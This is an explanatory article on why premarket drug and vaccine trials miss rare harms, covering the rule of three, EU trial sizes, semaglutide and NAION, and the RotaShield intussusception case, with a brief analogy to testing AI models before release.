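# Rare Drug Harms Missed by Premarket Trials and What They Imply for Rare AI Failures

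## How many patients it takes to see a rare harm

Before a company may sell a new medicine, it must test the medicine on people in controlled studies, called premarket trials, and submit the results to a regulator. The trials usually start with a few dozen healthy volunteers, move on to some hundreds of patients, and finish with larger trials that compare the medicine with a placebo (a dummy treatment) or an older drug. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decides whether the benefits outweigh the harms. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviews the evidence and the European Commission makes the decision. After approval, a drug that two thousand people have taken may reach millions within a few years, many of them older or sicker than anyone in the trials.

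Some harms are discovered only after a drug goes on sale, so regulators and companies keep collecting evidence, a practice called postmarketing surveillance. AI developers face a similar gap, because they test a model on thousands of inputs before release and users may then send it billions.

Comparing the two stages requires a common unit, the exposure, which is an occasion of use when the harm could occur. For a vaccine, an exposure is one dose. For a daily pill, it is usually one patient or one patient-year, meaning one person on the drug for one year. Two thousand patients on a drug for six months make a thousand patient-years.

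### The rule of three

Suppose a drug causes a certain harm in a fraction p of the people who take it, and n people take it in the trials. Each patient avoids the harm with probability 1 − p. If the patients' outcomes are independent, all n avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. For a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 people and a trial of 1,000 patients, this is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, so there is more than a one in three chance that the trial records no cases.

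Now take the situation after the trials, when n patients have taken the drug and none has had the harm. How high could p still be? Almost any small value is possible, so one has to decide how unlucky a result to allow for, and the convention is 5%. Set

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and take logarithms: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. The exact solution, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), appears in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, and the shortcut stays close to it even for modest numbers: with 30 patients the exact limit is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for any series of more than 30 patients. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom had begun to claim that their endoscopic operations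 had no complications whatever.

The result, 3/n, is an upper limit on the true rate, though people often misread it as an estimate. If the true rate were above 3/n, a trial of n patients would show no cases less than one time in twenty, but the true rate could also be zero. The limit applies to one harm at a time. If a drug had twenty separate harms, each occurring at exactly the limit, a trial of that size would miss one of them on average. The 3 is for 95% confidence, and 99% confidence requires 4.6 instead.

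Used in reverse, the rule gives the number of patients a trial needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, which is about three times the denominator of the rate. A trial needs about 3,000 patients for a harm that affects 1 in 1,000, and about 300,000 for a harm that affects 1 in 100,000.

The formula rests on assumptions that real trials only partly meet. Observations are not independent if the analyst counts doses instead of patients. Much of the risk lies in the patient's own body, so someone who has taken a pill safely for a hundred days has not supplied a hundred independent trials, and counting doses would make the evidence look far stronger than it is. The patients must also come from the population that will later use the drug. Trials exclude many people, and the formula cannot put a limit on the rate of a harm that occurs only in those people, however large n is. The count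 n also doesn't show how long each patient was exposed to the drug. The EU approved the skin gel Picato (ingenol mebutate) in 2012 after 1,165 people had used it in its development programme, none for longer than three days according to the public record. It came off the market in 2020 over a raised rate of skin cancer, which three-day patients would not have revealed, however many there were.

The last assumption is that investigators noticed every event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper, raises two questions about any claim of zero harms: how thoroughly did the investigators look, and how many patients did they follow for how long? The formula can account for the first. If investigators catch only a fraction d of the cases, the chance of recording a case in one patient is dp, and the upper limit becomes 3/(dn). For a trial of 1,787 patients, the limit is about 1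 in 600 if investigators catch every case and about 1 in 300 if they miss half.

The figure of 1,787 is the median number of people who took at least one dose of an ordinary medicine before the EU approved it. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) reports this median, based on the public assessment reports of all 498 new medicines that the EU approved centrally between 2011 and 2023. The counts include healthy volunteers. The median was 333 for orphan medicines, which are drugs with a special legal status for treating rare diseases, and 9,772 for the 29 vaccines. Only 46 of the 498 programmes included more than 5,000 people. The table gives 1 − (1 − p)^n, the chance that a programme of each size includes at least one case.

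| True rate of the harm | 333 patients | 1,787 patients | 5,000 patients | 9,772 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 96.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 28.3% | 83.3% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3% | 16.4% | 39.3% | 62.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 9.3% |
| Ceiling if no case occurs (3/n) | 1 in 111 | 1 in 596 | 1 in 1,667 | 1 in 3,257 |

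Even a small orphan programme is very likely to include at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 100 patients. At 1 in 10,000, the median ordinary programme has about a one in six chance of including a case, and only the vaccine programmes have a better than even chance. These are medians, so half the medicines in each group have a lower chance. At 1 in 100,000, a premarket trial of any normal size is very unlikely to include a case, though a drug with ten million users would still harm a hundred of them.

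### Why one case is seldom enough

The table overstates how well trials detect harms, because a case can occur in a trial without anyone recognising that the drug caused it. People in trials fall ill for reasons unrelated to the treatment. Specialists therefore call any harm that follows use of a drug an adverse event, and reserve the term adverse reaction for one that the drug caused. The background rate is how often the same event occurs among comparable people who do not take the drug. The relative risk is the rate among users divided by the background rate, so 1 means no difference and 2 means a doubling.

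Suppose a harm affects 1 in 1,000 untreated people a year, and a drug doubles that rate. Among 1,787 patients taking the drug for a year, one would expect 3.6 cases, compared with 1.8 if the drug had no effect. Even with no effect, four or more cases would occur about 11% of the time, so few regulators would reject a useful drug because of four cases. Four cases of a harm almost never seen in untreated people would be alarming. The number of patients a trial needs therefore depends as much on the background rate as on how often the drug causes the harm.

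A trial needs more patients if investigators wait for a second or third case before taking notice. To be 95% sure of seeing at least two cases of a harm that occurs at rate p, it needs about 4.7/p patients, and for at least three cases, about 6.3/p. For a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 patients, that means 4,700 or 6,300 patients, compared with 3,000 for a single case. A two-arm trial needs many more than that to distinguish a moderately raised rate from the background rate.

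Misjudging the background rate can also make a drug look harmful when it isn't. GLP-1 receptor agonists, such as Ozempic and Wegovy, imitate a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and appetite. After they went on sale, regulators received reports of suicidal thoughts among users. Suicidal thoughts are common among people who take no drug at all, so the reports alone could not show whether the drugs were responsible. In January 2024 the FDA could not settle the question because the individual trials had too few such events (Patient Care Online, 2026). It then pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials, with 60,338 people on a GLP-1 drug and 47,572 on placebo, and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour. In January 2026 it asked the makers to remove the warning from three products, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA moves to strike suicide risk warnings from 3 GLP-1s* (2026).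 Answering a concern raised by a handful of reports took more than 100,000 trial patients, about sixty times as many as an ordinary trial programme enrols.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators have long acknowledged in their guidance how little a premarket programme can show. In October 1994 the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), in which the regulators of Europe, Japan and the United States agree common technical rules with the industry, completed guideline E1. FDA published it in 1995 as *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety*. It covers drugs for the long-term treatment (more than six months) of non-life-threatening conditions, and it is still in force without an update.

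The drafters anticipated that about 1,500 people would take the drug before approval, including short-term users. Of these, 300 to 600 should take it for six months at the dose intended for patients, and 100 for at least a year. They expected a programme of this size to characterise well any event that affects about 1% of patients within three months, but not events rarer than 1 in 1,000. The table is consistent with this. With 1,500 patients and a harm of exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one case is 78%, but one case is too few to characterise the harm.

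The guideline's reason for studying 100 patients for a year is that if none of them has a serious event, there is "reasonable assurance" that the true yearly rate is no greater than 3%. This is the rule of three (3/100), though the guideline does not name it; solving (1 − p)^100 = 0.05 exactly gives 2.95%. Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013), in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, complain that the guideline gives no reasons for choosing 300 and 100, and Bouwman and colleagues repeat the complaint. It is a little unfair about the 100. The reason for the six-month figure, to catch delayed events "in the general range of 0.5%-5%", is vaguer. For an event with a rate of 0.5%, 600 patients are just enough to give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, while 300 patients would miss it 22% of the time.

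A ceiling of 3% a year is weak assurance for a medicine that people may take for decades, since it would allow up to 30,000 serious events a year among a million users. The drafters argued that most adverse events first appear, and are most frequent, in the first few months of treatment, though they conceded that their information was incomplete. They called for a larger database in some circumstances, such as when animal studies give a suspicious result, a related drug has a known problem, the benefit is so small that even a slight risk would outweigh it, or the drug may add to an already high background rate of illness. A smaller database may be enough when few people have the disease. Duijnhoven and colleagues still think the long-term numbers are too low and recommend studying 1,000 to 1,500 patients long term, which would lower the ceiling on an unseen yearly harm to between 0.2% and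 0.3%.

Duijnhoven and colleagues explain that the size of a premarket trial programme depends almost entirely on how many patients it takes to prove the drug works, and a useful effect generally shows up in far fewer people than a rare harm does. Larger trials also cost more and keep the drug from patients for longer. A regulator that required 30,000 patients for every medicine would catch more of the 1-in-10,000 harms but would also see many fewer medicines.

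### Whether trials are shrinking

The usual size of a premarket programme has not grown much in thirty years. Duijnhoven and colleagues cite an earlier count that found a median of 1,480 people among successful UK applications between 1987 and 1989. Their own count of 200 medicines that the EU approved between 2000 and 2010 found medians of 1,708 for ordinary medicines and 438 for orphan medicines. Given the later medians of 1,787 and 333, programmes appear to have stayed about the same size for ordinary medicines and become somewhat smaller for orphan medicines.

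Across all kinds of medicine, Bouwman and colleagues found that the yearly median fell from about 1,900 people in 2011 to generally under 900 from 2017 onwards. They attribute the fall to a changing mix of approvals, with more drugs for rare diseases and narrow groups of patients, and more approvals by routes that accept less evidence, such as conditional approval, in which the company promises further data later. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't give yearly medians for each kind of medicine, which would test it directly.

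The two studies' counts allow an indirect test. The table shows how common each kind of medicine was in each period, and how many of each kind had been studied in fewer than 1,000 people. "Intermediate" use means longer than a month but not indefinite, and most medicines in this category are cancer drugs.

| Kind of medicine | Share of approvals, 2000–2010 | Share of approvals, 2011–2023 | Under 1,000 people, 2000–2010 | Under 1,000 people, 2011–2023 |
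|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, chronic use | 42% | 31% | 12% | 16% |
| Ordinary, intermediate use | 14% | 17% | 56% | 59% |
| Ordinary, short-term use | 25% | 16% | 36% | 32% |
| Orphan | 20% | 35% | 79% | 84% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 37% | 50% |

If each kind of medicine had kept its earlier chance of a small programme and only the mix had changed, the share of all medicines tested in fewer than 1,000 people would have risen from 37% to 47%. It actually rose to 50%. The change in mix therefore accounts for about ten of the thirteen points, and a small shift towards smaller programmes within most categories accounts for the rest. This split is approximate because the two teams defined orphan medicines differently (the later one also counted drugs whose makers gave up the status at approval). Comparing two periods also cannot prove what drove the fall between 2011 and 2017, but the result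 supports the authors' interpretation more than it undermines it.

Another of their findings is less reliable. They report in their conclusion that the share of chronic-use medicines falling short of the E1 recommendations rose from 20% to 46% between the two studies. For the six-month recommendation, the 46% is 71 of 154 ordinary medicines. Only 14 of those 71 had a documented count below 300. The researchers had no usable count for the other 57, in some cases because the assessment report gave only total patient-years, so they recorded it as missing. In the earlier study, only 6 of 84 medicines lacked the figure. Among medicines with a known count, the share with at least 300 people on the drug for six months fell much less, from 92% to 86%.

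A change in the mix of drugs does not make small trials any better at detecting rare harms. If none of the 333 people in a drug's trials suffers a particular harm, it could still affect 1 in 111 patients. The problem is smaller for orphan drugs because few people will ever take them. If five thousand people in Europe have a disease, a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 patients may never occur among them. The problem is greater for drugs with ordinary trial programmes and very high sales.

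### Semaglutide and a rare loss of sight

Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic, Rybelsus and Wegovy for diabetes and obesity, is the most prominent recent example. About 15 million adults in the United States take it. In June 2025 the EMA's safety committee concluded that it can cause non-arteritic anterior ischaemic optic neuropathy (NAION), a loss of blood supply to the front of the optic nerve that causes sudden loss of vision, usually in one eye. EMA's *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect* (2025) gives the frequency as up to 1 in 10,000 users. Large studies of medical records suggested that the drug about doubles the risk in adults with type 2 diabetes, or roughly one extra case per 10,000 person-years of treatment.

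By the rule of three, a trial programme needs 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that strikes 1 in 10,000. The median programme for an ordinary chronic-use medicine in the EU had 2,253 people, which would give it about a one-in-five chance of seeing a case. When a side effect never occurred in the trials and surfaces only after approval, companies may not estimate its frequency from the number of reports they receive. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for drug-safety staff, the regulators' guidance is to use 3/n instead, where n is the number of trial patients. A company with 2,253 trial patients would then have to give a figure as high as 1 in 751, even for a harm that strikes 1 in 100,000, and could state 1 in 10,000 only if it had 30,000 patients. The guide acknowledges that this method can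 produce paradoxical results.

A trial of 30,000 patients would have included a case of NAION, but that case would not have been a reason to blame semaglutide. NAION also occurs in people who don't take the drug, and its background rate is uncertain. Britain's medicines regulator, in its notice *Semaglutide (Wegovy, Ozempic and Rybelsus)*, cites estimates for people with type 2 diabetes that range from 11.4 to 82 cases per 100,000 person-years. If 1,787 such patients took a placebo for a year, the chance of at least one case would be 18% at the low estimate and 77% at the high one, so a single case in the trials would have meant very little. To detect a doubling from a background rate of 1 in 5,000, a trial would need about 118,000 patients in each arm, based on figures from Duijnhoven and colleagues, and a background rate of 1 in 10,000 would require about twice as many.

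The FDA has since tried to approximate the impossible trial by pooling existing ones. FOX 5 NY's *What is NAION?* reports that the review covered 126 trials of GLP-1 drugs with more than 134,000 patients, of whom 78,217 received one of the drugs. BioSpace's *FDA orders class-wide GLP-1 label update* reports 15 probable cases of NAION, ten in people on the drugs and five in people on placebo, or 6.4 against 3.8 per 100,000 patient-years. The relative risk is about 1.7, but it rests on very little data. If the drugs had no effect, ten or more of the 15 cases would still occur in people on the drugs about one time in four, given the patient-years that those rates imply. So even the pooled trials of a whole drug class, with far more than the 30,000 patients needed to see a case, could not alone settle whether the drugs raise the risk.

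The case for a link between semaglutide and NAION rested mainly on records of ordinary use, and studies of those records have produced inconsistent results. The first, a single-centre study in 2024, found a risk 4.28 times as high in semaglutide users, with a confidence interval from 1.62 to 11.29. *Semaglutide and Nonarteritic Anterior Ischemic Optic Neuropathy*, which drew on 14 databases covering 37.1 million adults with type 2 diabetes, found a smaller increase. The FDA's study of health records found a higher risk than with one older class of diabetes drugs (DPP-4 inhibitors) but not than with another (SGLT2 inhibitors). Yet *New-Onset Nonarteritic Anterior Ischemic Optic Neuropathy and Initiators of Semaglutide*, a study of US veterans with type 2 diabetes, found double the risk compared with SGLT2 inhibitors. *The science of safety*, a review of the whole drug class, argues that none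 of the studies it discusses establishes causation, because diabetes and high blood pressure raise the risk of NAION and are common among people who take these drugs.

The EMA lists NAION as a side effect of semaglutide. The FDA ordered a warning for every GLP-1 drug, but its *MedWatch Alert* (2026) of 9 November refers only to a "potential increased risk". On balance, the studies make a modest real effect seem more likely than not, but its size is still uncertain.

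The veterans study also found a much higher frequency of NAION than the label gives. Over a median of 2.1 years, 0.29% of the veterans who started semaglutide developed NAION, against 0.13% of those who started the other drug. That is about 1 in 345 semaglutide users, compared with 1 in 10,000 on the label. The relative risk is the same as the EMA's, but the background rate is far higher. By the rule of three, a trial of about 1,000 patients like these, followed for two years, would probably have included a case. Whether a harm is too rare to appear in a trial therefore depends partly on who is enrolled.

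### How often drugs earn a later warning

Safety concerns have emerged after approval for many drugs besides semaglutide. In a 2017 *JAMA* paper, Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, up to February 2017. They counted three kinds of regulatory action: withdrawal for safety reasons, a new or extended boxed warning (the most prominent warning on an American label), and a formal safety communication to doctors and the public. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reported that 32% of the drugs had at least one such action over a median follow-up of 11.7 years. There were 123 actions: 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and 3 withdrawals. The median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years (Medical Xpress, 2017).

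Drugs that the FDA approved under its accelerated pathway or close to its legal deadline for a decision had significantly more of these events, as did biologics (medicines made from living cells or their products) and psychiatric drugs. The association with accelerated approval would be expected if approving drugs on less evidence lets more harms through, but these drugs also tend to treat more serious diseases and may simply be harsher. Most pivotal trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and last six months or less, according to The Hospitalist's account of the study.

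Regulatory actions are an imperfect measure of missed harms. A count of them includes every action, whatever the reason the trials missed the problem, and some actions are prompted by false alarms. The FDA's 2024 communication about suicidal thoughts would have been counted, for example, but two years later the agency found no support for the concern. Withdrawals are a far worse measure, and made up only 3 of the 123 safety actions in the American data. Bouwman and colleagues found that only one of their 498 European medicines, Picato, was withdrawn for safety reasons, and they infer that EU monitoring of drugs after approval has been adequate. But the companies themselves supplied the reasons for the other 41 withdrawals, all of them "commercial". The newest of the European medicines had also been on sale for only about two years when the count ended in October 2025, less than half the median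 wait for a first warning in the United States.

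## Two vaccines whose rare harms appeared in mass use

Vaccines are useful for studying how a rare harm gets past a trial and how people notice it afterwards, because each dose has a date and the maker knows roughly how many doses it has shipped. RotaShield, a vaccine against a diarrhoeal virus, caused a dangerous bowel obstruction in about 1 infant in 10,000, and US authorities halted its use less than eleven months after licensing it. In 2021 two COVID-19 vaccines turned out to cause an even rarer clotting disorder, but regulators recognised it within weeks.

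### Five cases among ten thousand infants

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In the 1990s it put about 50,000 American children in hospital each year and killed 20 to 40. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that it caused about 600,000 deaths a year worldwide. Wyeth Laboratories made RotaShield by combining a rhesus monkey rotavirus with genes from human strains. Infants swallowed three doses of the live vaccine, at two, four and six months. The FDA licensed it on 31 August 1998.

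The obstruction it caused, intussusception, occurs when one segment of bowel slides into the next like a closing telescope. Some infants need surgery. Unvaccinated infants get it too, and CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999) gives a background rate of 51 per 100,000 infants a year, based on New York hospital records from 1991 to 1997.

In the premarket trials, five of the 10,054 vaccinated infants had intussusception, compared with one of the 4,633 who received a placebo. The rate in the vaccine group was 2.3 times as high, but six cases are far too few to support that ratio. If the vaccine had no effect, five or more of the six cases would occur in the vaccine group about 39% of the time, because that group was more than twice as large. Ten thousand unvaccinated infants followed for a year would also have had about five cases.

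In March 1999 the CDC's advisory committee on immunisation gave a further reason to doubt that the vaccine had caused the cases. The 10,054 infants had received several different vaccines based on the rhesus virus, and only two of the five cases were in infants who had received the version that went on sale. Almost 7,000 infants had received that version at the licensed strength or higher, 2,208 of them in placebo-controlled trials. The committee concluded that the cases appeared to have followed vaccination without being caused by it.

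The timing of the cases looks more telling in hindsight, because three of the five infants became ill within six or seven days of a dose. At the New York rate, an infant's chance of developing intussusception in a given week is about 1 in 100,000. The trial infants received at most about 30,000 doses, so chance alone would produce about 0.3 cases in the week after a dose, and the probability of three or more would be below 1%. But nobody had singled out the first week before the cases occurred. An analyst who looks for a suspicious interval after seeing the data can often find one, especially since trials record many kinds of illness.

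The maker and the committee both acted on the cases. The label listed intussusception as a possible adverse reaction, and the committee asked doctors to report it. Wyeth also funded a follow-up study at Northern California Kaiser Permanente, a large health plan, as a condition of the licence, according to *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, a 2004 CDC review.

### How spontaneous reporting works

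The first warning came from spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and companies send in when they suspect that a product has harmed someone. In the United States, reports about vaccines go to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the CDC and the FDA run. Manufacturers must report every adverse event they hear of, doctors must report certain serious events, and anyone, including a parent, may report others. Agency staff look for unusual patterns and, when they find one, contact doctors and families for more information.

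Between 18 December 1998 and 2 June 1999, VAERS received ten reports of intussusception after RotaShield, compared with four for all other vaccines in the preceding eight years. By 7 July it had received fifteen for RotaShield. Thirteen of these infants fell ill after their first dose, and twelve within a week of a dose. Eight needed surgery, including one who lost seven inches of bowel. All fifteen recovered.

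Reports like these lack most of what an epidemiologist needs to calculate a risk. No one reports an infant who swallowed the vaccine and stayed well, so the number exposed has to come from another source, usually sales figures. Some reports describe coincidences or unconfirmed illnesses, and many real cases are never reported.

Researchers seldom know how many cases go unreported, but for RotaShield they could estimate the number. They used the capture-recapture method: if two independent lists cover the same population, the share of one list that also appears on the other shows roughly how complete the other is. *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) matched VAERS reports with cases from two studies of medical records, using birth date, sex, state and the dates of vaccination and diagnosis. It found 35 matches among 84 cases and estimated that VAERS had received 47% of all cases.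 If severe cases were more likely both to be reported and to turn up in the records, the two lists were not independent and the true figure is lower.

Even a 47% reporting rate is probably high for a spontaneous system. Intussusception is an emergency, and doctors confirm it with imaging and had been asked to watch for it. A headache or a low mood some weeks after a dose would be much less likely to be reported.

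Publicity also changes how many cases people report. By the end of 1999 VAERS had 112 reports of infants who had become ill before mid-August, up from fifteen in early July. None of these infants had been vaccinated after 16 July, when the CDC announced its concern. Much of the rise therefore came from doctors and parents reporting illnesses that they had not connected with the vaccine, or had not got round to reporting.

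### Comparing reports with other reports

Analysts can get round the missing number of users by comparing a product with the other products in the same database. Measures of this kind are called disproportionality statistics. The simplest, the proportional reporting ratio, uses four counts:

- a: reports of the event after the product
- b: reports of other events after the product
- c: reports of the event after all other products
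- d: reports of other events after all other products

The ratio is a/(a + b) divided by c/(c + d). It equals 1 if the event makes up the same share of reports for the new product as for the others. A common rule of thumb flags a pair for review if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the chi-squared statistic (a standard check against chance) is at least 4. The ratio is unstable when counts are small, so the FDA and the World Health Organization's monitoring centre use versions that pull it towards 1 until more reports accumulate.

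For RotaShield, a was 10 and c was 4. Suppose VAERS held 400 reports of all kinds for RotaShield and 80,000 for other vaccines. The ratio would be (10/400)/(4/80,000), or 500. The two totals are invented, but a ratio fifty times smaller would still be far above the threshold.

The ratio compares shares of reports, which depend on what people choose to report, so a ratio of 500 would not mean that the vaccine multiplied the risk by 500. Doctors had been asked to report intussusception after RotaShield, but not after other vaccines. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, a review of the evidence, adds that VAERS gained a search term for the condition as part of monitoring the new vaccine, so earlier reports may have been harder to find. The imbalance justified an investigation, but it could not establish that the vaccine raised the risk, or by how much.

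### Comparing reports with an expected number

In an observed-against-expected analysis, the analyst estimates how many cases would have occurred after vaccination by coincidence and compares that with the number reported. For its July 1999 estimate, the CDC used the number of doses given, the length of the risk period after each dose, and the background rate.

Wyeth had distributed about 1.8 million doses by 1 June and estimated that 1.5 million had been given. With a one-week risk period, those doses amount to 1,500,000 × 7/365, or about 28,800 infant-years. At 51 cases per 100,000 infant-years, one would expect 14.7 cases by coincidence, and the CDC gave a range of 14 to 16. VAERS had received reports of only 11 cases.

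Taken at face value, this result suggests that infants were slightly safer in the week after vaccination than at other times. The table shows how the result changes with under-reporting and later reports. The last row comes from *Intussusception among recipients of rotavirus vaccine* (2001), which counted confirmed reports up to December 1999 and took background rates from two databases.

| Cases within a week of a dose | Observed | Expected | Ratio |
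|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received by 7 July 1999 | 11 | 14.7 | 0.75 |
| The same reports, if VAERS received 47% of cases | 23 | 14.7 | 1.6 |
| Confirmed reports up to December 1999 | 60 | 7 to 16 | 3.8 to 8.6 |

The expected number in the last row varies by more than a factor of two because nobody knew the background rate well. Hospital records are an unreliable source for that rate. According to *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines* (Peter and Myers, 2002), one researcher reported at a 2001 workshop that up to 40% of children with intussusception stay less than 24 hours, which hospitals do not count as an admission. If the true background rate were half the New York figure, even the first row would show an excess.

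In 1999 the CDC said that the number of reports was within the expected range, but warned that the true number of cases could be much higher. In its 2004 review, it described the same fifteen reports as more than expected after allowing for under-reporting. That is consistent with the second row of the table, but the 47% estimate was not published until 2001, so in July 1999 officials had to guess how many cases had gone unreported.

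### From suspicion to withdrawal

Officials therefore looked for data that didn't depend on voluntary reports. At Kaiser Permanente, where 9,802 infants had received 16,627 doses, the rate of intussusception in the week after a dose was 314 per 100,000 infant-years, compared with 45 among infants who had never had the vaccine. After adjustment for age, the relative risk was 5.7, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 50. The interval is wide because the rate of 314 comes from a single infant, who fell ill three days after a dose. In Minnesota, the rate in the week after a dose was 292 per 100,000 infant-years, based on three infants.

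The CDC acknowledged that none of this was statistically significant, but on 16 July 1999 it recommended that doctors postpone vaccination until November. Its three sources of data pointed in the same direction, and waiting would do little harm because the next rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country. Wyeth suspended distribution the same day, according to the FDA's withdrawal notice.

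The decisive evidence came from a case-control study, in which researchers compare past exposure in people who have a disease with past exposure in similar people who do not. In *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*, Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues (2001) searched hospital records in 19 states and found 429 infants with intussusception. They compared these infants with 1,763 healthy infants matched by age and birth hospital. Because they found the cases through hospital records, the result did not depend on whether doctors had suspected the vaccine.

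RotaShield had been given to 17.2% of the infants with intussusception and 12.8% of the healthy ones, so the odds of vaccination were only about 1.4 times as high among the cases. But for the period 3 to 14 days after the first dose, the adjusted odds ratio was 21.7, with a confidence interval from 9.6 to 48.9. A second analysis, which used only infants who had intussusception and compared their risk soon after vaccination with their risk at other times, gave a ratio of 29.4. The vaccine's effect was concentrated in a short period after vaccination, so the comparison that ignored timing greatly understated it.

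Wyeth withdrew the vaccine on 15 October 1999. A week later the advisory committee withdrew its recommendation, according to CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*.

Researchers took longer to agree on the absolute risk. The CDC first estimated 1 case per 2,500 to 5,000 vaccinated infants. Murphy and colleagues estimated 1 in 4,670 to 9,474, and a study of 463,277 children in managed-care plans found about 1 in 11,000. The experts at the 2001 workshop agreed on roughly 1 in 10,000, with a range of 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 12,000.

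Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health disputed these figures. They compared total hospital admissions for intussusception before and during RotaShield's use and found hardly any increase. Their first study, of 10 states, put the risk between 1 in 66,000 and 1 in 302,000. A second, of 20 states, put it between 1 in 13,500 and 1 in 31,500. They suggested that the vaccine might cause some cases to occur earlier than they otherwise would have, so a rise soon after vaccination would be followed by a fall.

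Two findings count against this explanation. Follow-up of the managed-care children found that more than 21 days after a dose, vaccinated and unvaccinated infants had the same risk, but under the theory the vaccinated infants should have had a lower one. Admissions data could also easily have missed an increase. Murphy and colleagues calculated that a full national programme would raise the number of intussusception cases by 28%, but a national survey found that only 12.8% of infants had received the vaccine. At that level the increase would be about 3.6%, which ordinary year-to-year variation could hide. The workshop panel called the theory intriguing but unproven.

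### What it cost to look before approval

Merck was already testing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, when Wyeth withdrew RotaShield. A vaccine's premarket safety data normally come from 5,000 to 10,000 people (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008, *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*). By the rule of three, detecting a harm as rare as RotaShield's requires about 30,000 vaccinated infants, plus an equally large placebo group for a fair comparison. Merck planned a trial of at least 60,000 infants.

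The main outcome was intussusception within 42 days of any dose. The planners counted 102 days of risk for each infant, because some would receive their next dose after 30 days. At a background rate of 50 per 100,000 infant-years, they could expect about eight cases across both groups if the vaccine was harmless. Eight cases would be too few to show that the vaccine added no risk, so Merck and its advisers required only that the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk be no higher than 10. With eight cases, the trial would meet this requirement only if no more than four were in the vaccine group.

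To protect the infants in the trial, a second rule let an independent board recommend stopping once the vaccine group had a statistically significant excess of confirmed cases. The board learned which group each case belonged to as soon as it was confirmed. Simulated trials of a harmless vaccine stopped by mistake 6% of the time. Simulated trials of a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk stopped 85% to 91% of the time, depending on which CDC analysis supplied the pattern.

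The trial took four years at more than 500 sites in 11 countries. Staff contacted parents 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose and completed follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants. Results from the first 60,000 infants did not meet the standard, so Merck enrolled about 10,000 more. *Safety and Efficacy of a Pentavalent Human–Bovine (WC3) Reassortant Rotavirus Vaccine* (Vesikari, Matson et al., 2006) reported on 68,038 infants. Within 42 days of a dose, there were six cases of intussusception in the vaccine group and five in the placebo group, and the upper confidence limit on the relative risk was 6.4.

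GlaxoSmithKline tested its vaccine, Rotarix, on 63,225 infants in Latin America and Finland. In the 31 days after each dose, there were six cases of intussusception in the vaccine group and seven in the placebo group. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.91 fewer cases per 10,000 infants to 2.18 more. That excludes most or all of the range the CDC first estimated for RotaShield, which had been withdrawn because of this risk. But the trial, though more than six times the usual size, could not rule out the later consensus estimate of 1 in 10,000.

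Both vaccines turned out to carry a small risk of intussusception. *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (2014) examined 507,874 first doses of RotaTeq and found about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 3.2. A separate study of Rotarix estimated 5.3 extra cases per 100,000 infants given two doses, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *monovalent rotavirus vaccine elevates intussusception risk*. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* reports that studies in the United States, Australia, England, Mexico and Brazil put the two vaccines' risk at between 1 and 6 per 100,000, while studies in sub-Saharan Africa found no increase. At a rate of 1.5 per 100,000, about half an extra case would be expected among the 34,000 vaccinated infants in Merck's trial.

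Spontaneous reports missed this smaller risk too. In RotaTeq's first twenty months on the market, VAERS received 160 reports of intussusception. Nobody had measured what share of cases after RotaTeq were reported to VAERS. Analysts assumed 75% and found 0.91 times the expected number of cases in the week after a dose. If they had assumed 50%, close to the figure measured for RotaShield, the ratio would have been about 1.4.

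The country went about six years without a rotavirus vaccine before safer ones arrived. RotaTeq received its US licence in 2006 and Rotarix in 2008, according to Infectious Disease Alert's *Rotavirus Vaccine and Intussusception* (2010). The advisory committee had cited an estimate that a national RotaShield programme would prevent 34,000 hospital admissions and 13 deaths a year. Over six years, that is about 200,000 admissions and 80 deaths. Vaccinating all of the roughly four million infants born each year would have caused about 400 cases of intussusception a year, or some 2,500 over the same period. At the 0.3% death rate that Peter and Myers give for developed countries, seven or eight of those cases would have been fatal.

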